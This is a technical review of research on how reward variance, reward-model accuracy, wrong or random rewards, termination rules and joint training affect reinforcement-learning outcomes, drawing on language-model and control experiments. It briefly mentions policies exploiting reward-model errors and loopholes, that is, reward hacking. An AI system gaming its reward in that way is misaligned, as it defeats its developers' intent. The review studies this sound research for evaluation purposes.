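Razin and colleagues prove that the time it takes policy gradient to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the guaranteed minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The bound applies to increases in both the true reward and the learned one. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, was already known to shrink with the variance. Razin and colleagues show that its higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once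 training starts.

Training can slow down far more than the bound guarantees. In the two-answer example, the flatter reward is the original multiplied by 0.02, plus a constant. Without the penalty for leaving the initial policy, training with exact gradients takes 50 times as long, while the bound guarantees a factor of only about 14. A researcher could undo this slowdown by multiplying the reward by 50. But rescaling the reward to a standard range does not help if outputs that the policy almost never gives take up most of that range, because the rewards for common outputs remain close together.

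A reward model's accuracy can be a very bad guide to how quickly it improves a policy. For any initial policy, one can prove that there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount, because it gives nearly the same reward to every output the policy is at all likely to produce. There is also a reward model that raises the true reward quickly even though it is nearly always wrong about which of two outputs is better. It gives a high reward to one good output and may rank all the others in reverse order. It then has to get right only the pairs that include the good output, which make up 2/N of all pairs when there are N possible outputs, or 0.2% when there are 1,000. The time it needs is at most proportional to one over the initial probability of the good output, so it too depends on an initial policy that sometimes produces that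 output.

Perfect accuracy is a weaker condition than fidelity, because a policy usually spreads probability over several outputs. Suppose three outputs have true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. A policy that always gives the middle output earns 0.6, and one that gives the other two equally often earns 0.5. A reward model that scores the outputs 0, 0.1 and 1 has perfect accuracy but ranks the second policy higher, with a return of 0.5 against 0.1. The theorem therefore does not by itself prove that training on a faithful reward can be arbitrarily slow. The two-answer example does, since multiplying the true reward by a tiny positive number keeps all policies in the same order and slows plain policy gradient in proportion.

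The theorem about accuracy assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate parameter for each output, so Razin and colleagues also ran experiments on ordinary language models. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward, which let them compute accuracy and true return. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many of the comparisons were between outputs of the initial policy, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and how many came from a standard dataset. They made a sixth reward by flattening ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they measured the following.

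| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% policy outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
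| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy was trained three times on each reward. The flattened reward raised the true return significantly more slowly than less accurate rewards did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true return correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

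The negative correlations do not show that accuracy is harmful, because the experimenters deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward that was hard to learn from, and with so few rewards it strongly affects the result. They note that the relationship can differ with another set of reward models. The comparison between the flattened reward and the others is stronger evidence, because the flattened reward ranked outputs perfectly and still did not train the best policy.

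### How partial credit can stall training

A reward can also start with plenty of variance and lose it during training. Shang and colleagues attribute this to mediocre answers. Suppose a model gives a bad answer with probability 0.89, a mediocre one with probability 0.10 and the best one with probability 0.01, and that their true rewards are 0, 0.6 and 1. The average reward is 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.07. The push on each answer's logit (the number from which the model computes the answer's probability) is the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

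| Answer | Probability | True reward | Push under the true reward | Altered reward | Push under the altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.89 | 0 | −0.0623 | 0 | −0.0089 |
| Mediocre | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.053 | 0 | −0.001 |
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0093 | 1 | 0.0099 |

Under the true reward, training pushes the mediocre answer up more than five times as hard as the best one, because the model gives the mediocre answer ten times as often. If the mediocre answer is scored 0 instead, training no longer pushes it up, and the push on the best answer barely changes.

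As the model gives the mediocre answer more often, the average reward approaches 0.6. The best answer is still 0.4 better than average, but the push on it is multiplied by its small probability. If the model gives the mediocre answer 99.9% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time, that push is about 0.0004. The reward variance has then fallen from 0.041 at the start to about 0.00016, so training has become slow for the reason Razin and colleagues describe. The initial variance would not have predicted this, since it is lower under the altered reward, at 0.0099. Shang and colleagues point out that the altered reward also has the lower initial variance in their theorem.

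The example shows only how the probabilities change at first, and it doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem. There, the bad answer loses so much probability that the best answer initially gains some, though more slowly than the mediocre one. The theorem assumes that bad answers are already fairly rare and that the best answer is far rarer than the mediocre one. Under these conditions, the best answer loses probability until the model almost always gives the mediocre answer. If p is the initial probability of the best answer, reaching a nearly optimal return takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13) under the true reward, and at most on the order of p^(−1) under the altered one.

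As the theorem claims, the difference between these times grows without limit as p shrinks. Their guaranteed ratio grows only as p^(−1/13), so p has to shrink by a factor of 10¹³ for the guaranteed slowdown to grow tenfold. Evidence that the effect is large therefore has to come from experiments. In small simulations with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the policy stalled on the answer worth 0.8, and the delay grew as the best answer became rarer.

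The same formula lets Shang and colleagues sort errors in a reward by their effect on training:

- An error is harmful if it scores a bad answer above the best one, since the policy may then learn to give the bad answer. It is also harmful if it gives a common bad answer a middling score, because training can stall there even though the best answer still scores higher.
- An error is usually benign if the answer's score stays below the policy's initial average reward, unless the answer is one of the best, because such an answer generally attracts no probability. An error on an answer that the policy almost never gives is benign too, but the proof requires the answer to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts.
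- An error is beneficial if it gives a low score to a mediocre answer that the policy gives more often than the best one.

This classification depends on the policy as well as the reward, so the same error can help one model and harm another. It also depends on how similar the answers are. In the simplest version of the theory, learning one answer does not directly affect the logit of any other. When the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning the mediocre answer can help the model learn the best one, and when they are very similar, the partial credit may even be necessary. If learning one hinders learning the other, the stall gets worse and can become permanent. Accuracy measures that weight errors by harm also rely on this classification.

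Shang and colleagues tested the idea on prompts with two constraints, such as a requirement to start the response with a verb. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with either partial credit, which gave 0.5 for each constraint met, or an all-or-nothing reward, which gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the untrained model met one constraint noticeably more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit but both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially met both about equally often, either reward tended to work. In one exception, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit despite a large initial difference.

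In this experiment, the goal was full correctness, so partial credit was the error. If a user values a half-right response half as much as a fully correct one, the partial reward is accurate, and judging it by a policy that stalls on the easier constraint gives a false negative. Partial credit is also an obvious remedy for the task with ten choices, where an all-or-nothing reward gives the agent nothing to learn from. Shang and colleagues cite work in which the initial policy almost never gave a fully correct output, and training on partial credit before switching to full correctness beat training on full correctness throughout. So whether partial credit helps depends mainly on whether the policy already succeeds often enough to learn from its successes.

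### Rewards that suit one model and not another

A reward model can be easy for one language model to learn from and hard for another, because reward variance depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues prove this with two excellent outputs and two reward models. Each reward model gives a high reward to a different one of these outputs and the same low reward to everything else. A policy that sometimes produces the first output but almost never the second learns quickly from the reward model that favors the first, and arbitrarily slowly from the other. The result is reversed for a policy that sometimes produces the second output but almost never the first. The two policies can start with the same true return.

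They then trained several language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on four public reward models, the largest of which had 8 billion. No reward model was best for every language model. High variance makes training fast, whether or not the true reward improves. RM-Gemma-2B, for example, induced the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in learned reward, but it was inaccurate, and those gains did not carry over to the true reward.

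Larger experiments by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also show that the match between reward model and policy matters. Their benchmark mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four. They used each of 17 reward models to train the same initial policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, and averaged each trained policy's scores on nine tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. The initial policy averaged 54.1. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies with similar averages, close to the 60.3 of a model trained directly on preference data without a separate reward model.

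PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different models. The mismatched reward models started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which descends from the same pretrained Llama model as the Tulu policy, so a difference in later training was enough to lower the results. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The mismatched reward models included some of the best on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues tried weakening the penalty for moving away from the initial policy, but this did not close the gap.

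They also tested reward models without further training the policy, using best-of-N sampling. The policy generates N answers, here 16, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this, since only the order of the answers matters. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a 0.87 correlation with the average result of best-of-16 sampling. A reward model that does well in best-of-N sampling but badly in PPO can evidently rank the initial policy's answers.

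This does not prove that the mismatched rewards were faithful and the optimizer failed. These rewards may have induced too little variance, as Malik and colleagues' citation of Razin's work suggests. But PPO changes the policy's answers during training, and a reward model may make serious errors on the new answers, which would be a reward gap. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint for each reward model across a variety of settings, which gives each reward a fair chance but hides how often an ordinary run would have failed.

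### Training on the true reward as a control

To find out whether the optimizer is to blame, experimenters usually train another policy on the true reward, with the same algorithm, settings and budget. This requires knowing the true reward or having a stand-in for it, such as ArmoRM. If this control policy also fails, the optimizer can't solve the task even with a correct reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, such a control would have shown that PPO's failure couldn't be blamed on a learned reward.

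The learned reward may still be wrong when the control fails. In the earlier example, the best possible return was 100, and policies trained on three different learned rewards each got 60. Suppose a policy trained on the true reward also gets 60. The optimizer has then lost 40 points with a correct reward, so a return of 60 is no evidence against the learned one. But the control can't show which of the three learned rewards was correct and which two were wrong, because its result is the same in each comparison.

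If the control instead reaches 95 while the policy trained on the learned reward stays at 60, the learned reward is often wrong, especially if the difference persists over many seeds. But the control tests how well the optimizer handles the true reward, and a faithful learned reward can be harder for the same optimizer, as some of the shaped Cart Pole rewards were. A learned reward can accidentally include an unhelpful potential or have too small a scale, and the control will not reveal either problem. Longer training, a different learning rate or a second algorithm might reveal it, if the gap to the control then closes.

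A policy trained on a learned reward can earn a higher true return than the control, a policy trained on the true reward, even though some experimenters treat the control's return as the best that a learned reward could achieve. In the experiments of Razin and colleagues, the true reward had a variance of 0.256, lower than that of all five learned rewards. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward raised the true return faster than training on the true reward did, even though the learned reward misjudged at least a third of the pairs of outputs from the initial policy. At that point, the ratio of its return to the control's would have exceeded 1. The learned reward lost this advantage with longer training, as the true return levelled off sooner and could start to fall when the policy exploited the reward model's errors.

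## How can a wrong or random reward train a good policy?

The learned rewards in those experiments made many mistakes, but each carried some information about which answers were good. Experimenters have also trained good policies on rewards that carry none. The good behaviour then comes from the recorded data, from the policy that training starts with, or from the rules that decide when an episode ends. Anyone who looks only at the return will credit the reward with it. (The beneficial errors described earlier are a different matter, because they help only if the reward is right about the best answer.)

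### Data that already contain the good behaviour

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps, without acting in the environment during training. Each step consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, so researchers can change the rewards and leave everything else the same. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) did this with three wrong rewards: zero on every step, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward multiplied by −1.

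One of the tasks was hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as possible without falling. The true reward gives 1 for each step the robot stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The table shows average scores over ten seeds for ATAC, a widely tested offline algorithm, on a scale where an expert gets about 100. The imitation column gives scores for a policy that copies the recorded actions.

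| Source of the recorded data | Data | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Middling policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Mixture of policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |

With data from the middling policy, all three wrong rewards trained better policies than the true reward did. The negated reward penalizes the robot for every step it stays up and for moving forward, yet the robot trained on it stayed up for 998 of a possible 1,000 steps. The middling policy lasted 457 steps on average, and the policy trained on the true reward lasted 808.

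The comparison is not entirely fair to the true reward. Li and colleagues removed the steps in which the robot falls when they trained on wrong rewards, but not when they trained on the true reward. When they removed those steps for the true reward too, its score on the random policy's data rose from 5.6 to 18.8, so much of its deficit in that row came from keeping those steps. On the middling data, its score rose only from 84.8 to 88.1. They also tried four settings of ATAC's pessimism for each dataset and reward and kept the one with the highest true score, which a user who doesn't know the true reward could not do.

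A wrong or random reward can train a good policy because of how offline algorithms handle gaps in the data. The records don't show what happens after an action nobody tried, and an algorithm that guessed optimistically would pursue rewards that don't exist. Most offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic and assume that any unrecorded action has a bad outcome.

Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with a grid that contains a key, worth 1, and lava, worth −1. The recorded runs are mostly poor and don't cover the whole grid. Runs that touched lava ended there, while the others continued until a time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. The learner starts from the lowest possible values and subtracts a penalty from the value of each action in each state. The penalty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the data contain that action in that state.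 The learner produced the same policy from all three wrong rewards, and that policy reached the key, while a policy that imitated the data did not.

A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose the learner has three recorded runs and must choose one to follow. In one, the agent touches lava on the third step and the record stops. In another, it wanders until the record stops after 20 steps. In the last, it reaches the key on the sixth step and stays there. The discount is 0.9, and the learner assumes that each step after the end of a record earns −1. The unrecorded future then costs 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 for the lava run, 0.9²⁰ × 10 = 1.22 for the wandering run, and nothing for the key run. Adding the recorded rewards gives these estimates:

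| Run | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward (average 0.5) | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the key | 0.59 | 0 | 5 | −0.59 |
| Wanders | −1.22 | −1.22 | 3.18 | −1.22 |
| Touches lava | −8.1 | −7.29 | −5.94 | −6.48 |

The order is the same in every column, because the penalty for the missing future outweighs the recorded rewards. The longest record is also the best run, because whoever collected the data cut the bad runs short. If all three records had the same length, the penalty would be the same for each, and an agent trained on the negated reward would go into the lava.

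Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes whatever reward it receives while keeping the agent, in the long run, within situations that the data cover. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. If every policy that stays within the data is nearly optimal, any reward will produce a nearly optimal policy. So if the data include what the best policy would do, an offline agent can succeed either because the reward is correct or because the data are biased in the agent's favour. In the extreme case, the data come from an optimal policy, and the agent can stay within them only by copying that policy.

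The theory also predicts when the reward should matter, and the experimental results mostly match. In halfcheetah, a running task, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so episode length doesn't indicate quality. Training with the wrong rewards usually did no better than imitation on this task. On data from a random policy, CQL, another offline algorithm, scored 30.7 with the true reward and between −5.4 and 1.0 with the wrong ones. In hopper, the data from a mixture of policies include many ways to stay up, some much better than others, and training with the true reward clearly works better. Researchers usually prefer varied data because they allow better policies, but such data are also better for testing a reward, since the result depends more on it.

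The policy's score also depends on the algorithm. On the hopper mixture, CQL scored 79.7 with the true reward and less than 8 with any of the wrong ones, while ATAC scored at least 48 with every wrong reward. A researcher who tested the zero reward with ATAC might therefore think it had captured a good part of the task, but would reject it after testing it with CQL.

Li and colleagues found similar results in 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Each dataset had 10 runs by a hand-written controller and 100 by the same controller with noise added. When trained with wrong rewards, ATAC and a related algorithm, PSPI, generally did at least as well as imitation on goals that were not in the data. CQL's results varied by task. It closed a drawer in 91% of attempts with the true reward and in 96 to 99% with the wrong ones, but it opened a door in 82% of attempts with the true reward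 and at most 12% with the wrong ones.

In these datasets, the learner treats an attempt that reaches the goal as staying there forever, while a failed attempt times out after 500 steps. Li and colleagues added this convention themselves and say that the data would generally have no favourable bias without it. So how an experimenter records success can determine whether a negated reward trains a working policy.

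This matters for reward learning because researchers test learned rewards on the same datasets. Li and colleagues note that Shin, Dragan and Brown, while developing benchmarks for offline preference learning, had already seen zero and random rewards train good policies. On such a dataset, a method that has learned nothing about people's preferences can look successful. Conversely, if the data favour behaviour that the user doesn't want, even the correct reward may train a bad policy, and the rollout method then gives a false negative.

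### Language models that improve on random rewards

A pretrained language model starts with a great deal of useful behaviour, and training can bring it out even if the reward is arbitrary. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from Alibaba that specializes in mathematics. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Shao and colleagues report these gains in accuracy:

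| What the reward favours | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that match an incorrect label | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random reward) | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Other models benefit much less. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the training with a Llama model of similar size from Meta. Random rewards helped it little or not at all and eventually made it worse.

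The gain is puzzling because random rewards should have no effect on average. GRPO, the algorithm used here, compares the scores of answers within a group. If those scores are random, GRPO is as likely to lower an answer's probability as to raise it.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, a limit on how much one update can change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 can't hit the limit, because its probability would have to reach 1.08. Clipping therefore restricts chance increases for rare tokens but not for common ones. If this strengthens what the model already does most often, and that works well for mathematics, its accuracy will rise.

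Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated how large this bias can be and concluded that it is too small to guide learning. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's answers less varied, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate. They suggest instead that a random reward does damage when it favours a wrong answer, so a strong model, which gives fewer wrong answers, suffers less damage and is more likely to improve. This explanation accounts more easily for the reduced damage than for a gain of 20 points. They also report gains in Llama and in QwQ, another model family, contrary to the usual finding.

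Wu and colleagues think that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On a newer set of problems, LiveMathBench, neither model completed any problem exactly. This is hard to explain unless Qwen had seen many of the MATH-500 problems in pretraining. On this view, training with random rewards makes the model more likely to recall answers it has already memorized.

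Wu and colleagues tested whether the model's general strength could explain the gains by training it on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have memorized. Only correct rewards produced a steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. They conclude that the model's strength does not explain the gains. This is good evidence against a general benefit from random rewards, but it doesn't show that memorization explains the whole gain on MATH-500, because long calculations test a narrower skill than competition problems.

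Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorized answers inside the model. As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, the probability it gave to the MATH-500 answers rose, but the probability it gave to the full text of problem and answer fell. In Llama and another model, OLMo, both probabilities fell. The researchers traced the recall of answers to a few middle layers, and could raise or lower the scores on memorized problems by adjusting particular neurons there. But accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that training improved the format of the answers and drew out abilities the model already had.

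Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's accuracy drops sharply when questions are in the official chat format, which the base model had not been trained to use. Much of the apparent improvement only restores the accuracy it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing their reported scores with official or standardized ones. Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and colleagues, who also attribute the gains to the evaluation, along with details of the algorithm. In that work, random rewards didn't help consistently and sometimes did harm.

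The newest experiments make it harder to explain such gains by memory alone. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took published copies of OLMo-2 7B from many points in its original training and trained them further on synthetic arithmetic word problems. For copies from early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than about half a point on average. For the copy from the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points, from a start of 2.5%, and random rewards raised it by 4.3 points. For a copy from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun using more carefully selected data, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points, from a start of 13.5%.

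Four of the eight runs behind that last average reached between 59 and 77.5% and produced most of the gain. The average change also varied across the twelve copies from this later stage, from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three of them.

Mao and colleagues also tested the explanation based on model strength. They recorded answers from two copies of the model, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, then gave the answers random rewards and trained both copies on each set. With the earlier copy's answers, the earlier copy gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With the later copy's answers, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Better answers helped both copies, but the later copy gained more from either set, so the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward can't be the whole explanation.

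In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with meaningless strings of random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, some runs improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They infer that the prompt evokes useful behaviour that random updates sometimes reinforce. They accept that the change may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of choosing words.

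*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards, still treats why wrong or random rewards can help as an open question. Memorization explains the gains on MATH-500 well, but it can't explain gains on newly generated problems. It is also unclear how often random rewards help models other than Qwen. The survey reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, learned almost as well as usual when the reward was reversed on 40% of the questions, but learned nothing when it was reversed on half.

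The reward deserves no credit for the good policy under any of these explanations. Mao and colleagues prove that independent random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, as long as the experimenters don't use the correct answers to choose between runs or to decide when to stop. The highest accuracies in their paper come from the best of several runs, and picking the best run requires the correct answers, so the average across runs is a better measure of what random rewards can do.

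### Rules about when an episode ends

Even a constant reward can train a good policy if the agent's behaviour affects how long the episode lasts. An agent that earns c on each of T steps has a return of c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). If c is positive, the return rises with T, so the agent learns to keep the episode going. If c is negative, it learns to end the episode as soon as possible.

In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 per step until the pole falls, a learned reward of 0.3 on every step ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. In Mountain Car, where the agent gets −1 per step until the car reaches the top of the hill, a constant reward of −0.3 also ranks policies correctly. Swapping the two constants would make the Cart Pole agent drop the pole at once and leave the Mountain Car agent with no reason to climb.

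These constants work only because the rule for ending the episode already describes the task. If every Cart Pole episode ran for the same number of steps, whether or not the pole fell, every policy would earn the same return from a reward of 0.3 per step, and the agent would have no reason to balance the pole.

Rewards of both signs occur in adversarial imitation learning, a method that learns a reward by comparing the agent with an expert. A classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert, and the agent receives a higher reward for steps that look like the expert's. Two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. If the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every step, the agent receives 0.69 per step with the first formula and −0.69 with the second.

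In hopper, the positive version would teach the robot to stay up, which is a large part of the task, and the negative version would teach it to fall immediately. In a task that ends at a goal, the positive version can keep the agent away from the goal, as adding 0.2 to every reward did in the five-state corridor. The negative version would teach it to reach the goal quickly, or to go over a cliff if falling off also ends the episode. Neither discriminator has learned anything, but an experimenter who compares the two versions only in hopper may conclude that one has learned far more than the other.

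A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), gives 0 when D is 0.5, so it doesn't favour long or short episodes while the discriminator has learned nothing. It can favour one or the other later. For example, if the discriminator easily recognizes the agent's steps, D is below 0.5 on most of them, so most rewards are negative and the agent again does best to end the episode early. Making all episodes equally long removes the effect of a constant in the reward, because every policy then collects it the same number of times.

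### Subtracting what an uninformative reward achieves

Li and colleagues recommend training offline algorithms on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to see how much of a score comes from using the reward. The same control works for a learned reward. The experimenter trains one policy on it and another on an uninformative reward, with the same data, initial policy, algorithm, budget and rules for ending episodes. Only the difference in true return counts as the learned reward's contribution. In the Qwen experiment, this method would attribute 7.7 of the correct reward's 29.1 points to the reward itself.

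The experimenter has to choose the uninformative reward carefully. A constant reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from, so the model would not change and the control would not show the 21.4-point gain that random rewards produced. In Cart Pole, a random reward between 0 and 1 favours survival, but a reward of zero does not. Shuffling the learned reward's outputs among the recorded steps or sampled answers is a sensible choice, because it preserves their sign and scale but removes their connection to behaviour. A negated reward isn't a suitable control, because it contains as much information about the task as the original.

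Both policies also need the same tuning. If the experimenter uses the true return to choose settings or runs for one of them, that choice adds information the reward did not supply. When random rewards produce results as scattered as those in the OLMo experiments, a few runs of each kind are too few to measure the difference reliably.

A small difference doesn't show that the learned reward is wrong. With the middling hopper data, the true reward scored 84.8 and the zero reward 94.0, a difference of −9.2, because the true reward could add almost nothing to what the data already provided. In the OLMo experiments, with the same task and the same correct reward, the difference was about zero early in pretraining and 75 points at the end. The difference measures what a reward adds to a particular starting point, so a reward that adds nothing to one model or dataset may be essential for another.

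A reward can also be wrong even if it improves the policy more than random rewards do. Rewarding Qwen for incorrect answers produced a gain of 24.1 points, 2.7 more than random rewards did. If that difference is not just noise, the comparison with random rewards counts in favour of a reward for wrong answers.

The control also can't detect a mistake that never affects the trained policy. In the example from Gleave and colleagues, three states are worth 10, 5 and 0, and the learned reward ranks the two worse states in the wrong order. An agent that picks a state at random earns 5 on average, while an agent trained on the learned reward earns 10, the same as an agent trained on the true reward. The learned reward therefore scores as well as the true reward despite its mistake.

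## Why can a new policy fail on a reward that trained the first one well?

In most of the experiments so far, the reward stayed fixed while the policy trained on it. Many reward-learning methods instead train the two together, and researchers then report the resulting policy's return. That policy has trained on a series of reward functions, each adjusted to what the policy was doing at the time. The researchers keep only the last function, and a new policy trained on it alone can perform far worse.

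### Rewards that change as the policy learns

Learning from preferences often runs in a loop. The current policy acts, people compare clips of its behaviour, the researchers refit the reward function with the new comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated function until the next round. Suppose an early function gives a running robot high scores for throwing itself forward and falling. The policy learns to do this, and people see the falls in the next clips and mark them down. The next function then scores falling low, so the mistake lasts one round of training.

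The loop corrects only the reward function's mistakes that the policy runs into. By the end of training, the policy is skilled and rarely acts like a beginner, so recent clips contain little information about how to score one.

Adversarial imitation learning has a similar loop, with a discriminator in place of human judges. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator can't distinguish the policy's steps from the expert's. The reward is then constant wherever that policy goes, so a new policy can learn almost nothing from it there.

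Elsewhere, the reward depends on what the discriminator retains from earlier rounds, which may be very little. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, point out that neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones. They trained a policy adversarially on the running task HalfCheetah and saved the discriminator every five rounds. They then trained another policy on the true reward and recorded its behaviour at every stage. The early discriminators recognized poor running accurately, but the final one gave it a higher reward than good running. They therefore average the rewards from all the saved discriminators.

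Older algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning avoided this problem by training a policy to completion each time they changed the reward, which took a lot of computation. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains that this gives some assurance that a policy trained from scratch on the final reward will do well. Newer algorithms save computation by training the policy only a little between changes to the reward, but they lose that assurance. In the paper's experiments on continuous control tasks, agents retrained on rewards from the newer algorithms were consistently suboptimal, even in the environment that the demonstrations came from.

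Retraining worked better when Sapora and colleagues used several reward models together, a more stable loss function and random resets of the policy during joint training. The resets plausibly help because the reward model trains again on the behavior of inexperienced policies. Newer methods can also avoid the failure. McKinney and colleagues cite work by Ni and colleagues in which new policies matched the expert.

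### Retraining in PointMaze

Gleave and colleagues measured how much difference retraining makes in PointMaze, where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They used two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), one whose reward depends only on the state and one whose reward also depends on the action. They froze each reward and trained new policies on it, using nine seeds, and did the same with the true reward and two rewards learned by other methods. They also trained new policies in a second maze, where the wall is in a different place and a policy from the original maze runs straight into it. The table shows average true returns, and values closer to zero are better.

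| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, same maze | New policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned by regression | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, so both rewards would pass the rollout method. New policies trained on the same rewards in the same maze had returns five to six times as negative. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the steps the jointly trained policies took, but not for the different steps a new policy takes.

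An unlucky seed probably does not explain the failure. For the state-only reward, both ends of the 95% interval for the average return round to −27.3, so the new policies must have done almost equally badly. Gleave and colleagues ran AIRL five times and kept the run with the highest true return, which makes the jointly trained policies look better than usual. But each reward comes from the same run as its policy, so this choice does not explain why the reward failed to train a new policy.

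The rewards learned by regression and from preferences did much better, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of joint training because the AIRL rewards were also based on different information. Gleave and colleagues fitted the regression and preference rewards to steps sampled independently of any policy in training and labelled using the true reward, while AIRL used only an expert's demonstrations.

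In the maze with the moved wall, the preference reward trained better policies than the true reward did, and the 95% intervals for the two averages do not overlap. The AIRL rewards failed there too. Someone who knew only that the state-only reward had gone from −5.43 in the original maze to −22.7 in the new one might blame the wall. The −27.3 in the original maze shows that the reward could not train a new policy even before the wall moved. (AIRL rewards can also depend on an environment's dynamics, which is a separate cause of failure.)

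### When a better first policy leaves a worse reward

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* already tested rewards this way in 2018 and found the loopholes in Hero. McKinney and colleagues note that this test took up only half a page and did not examine what makes such failures more likely or more severe.

To address that question in their own experiments, they learned rewards for HalfCheetah from 2,000 comparisons between short clips. A program generated the comparisons from the true reward using the Bradley-Terry model. They varied the budget, which is the total number of steps the policy trained for during reward learning. The number of comparisons stayed the same, so a larger budget meant more training between rounds. With 50 rounds, a budget of 1 million steps allows 20,000 per round, and 8 million allows 160,000. For each budget, they ran reward learning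 ten times and trained five new policies on each frozen reward, with the same algorithm and settings as before.

A larger budget produced better jointly trained policies but worse new ones. A researcher who chose the budget that gave the jointly trained policy the highest return would therefore have chosen the rewards that were worst for training a new policy.

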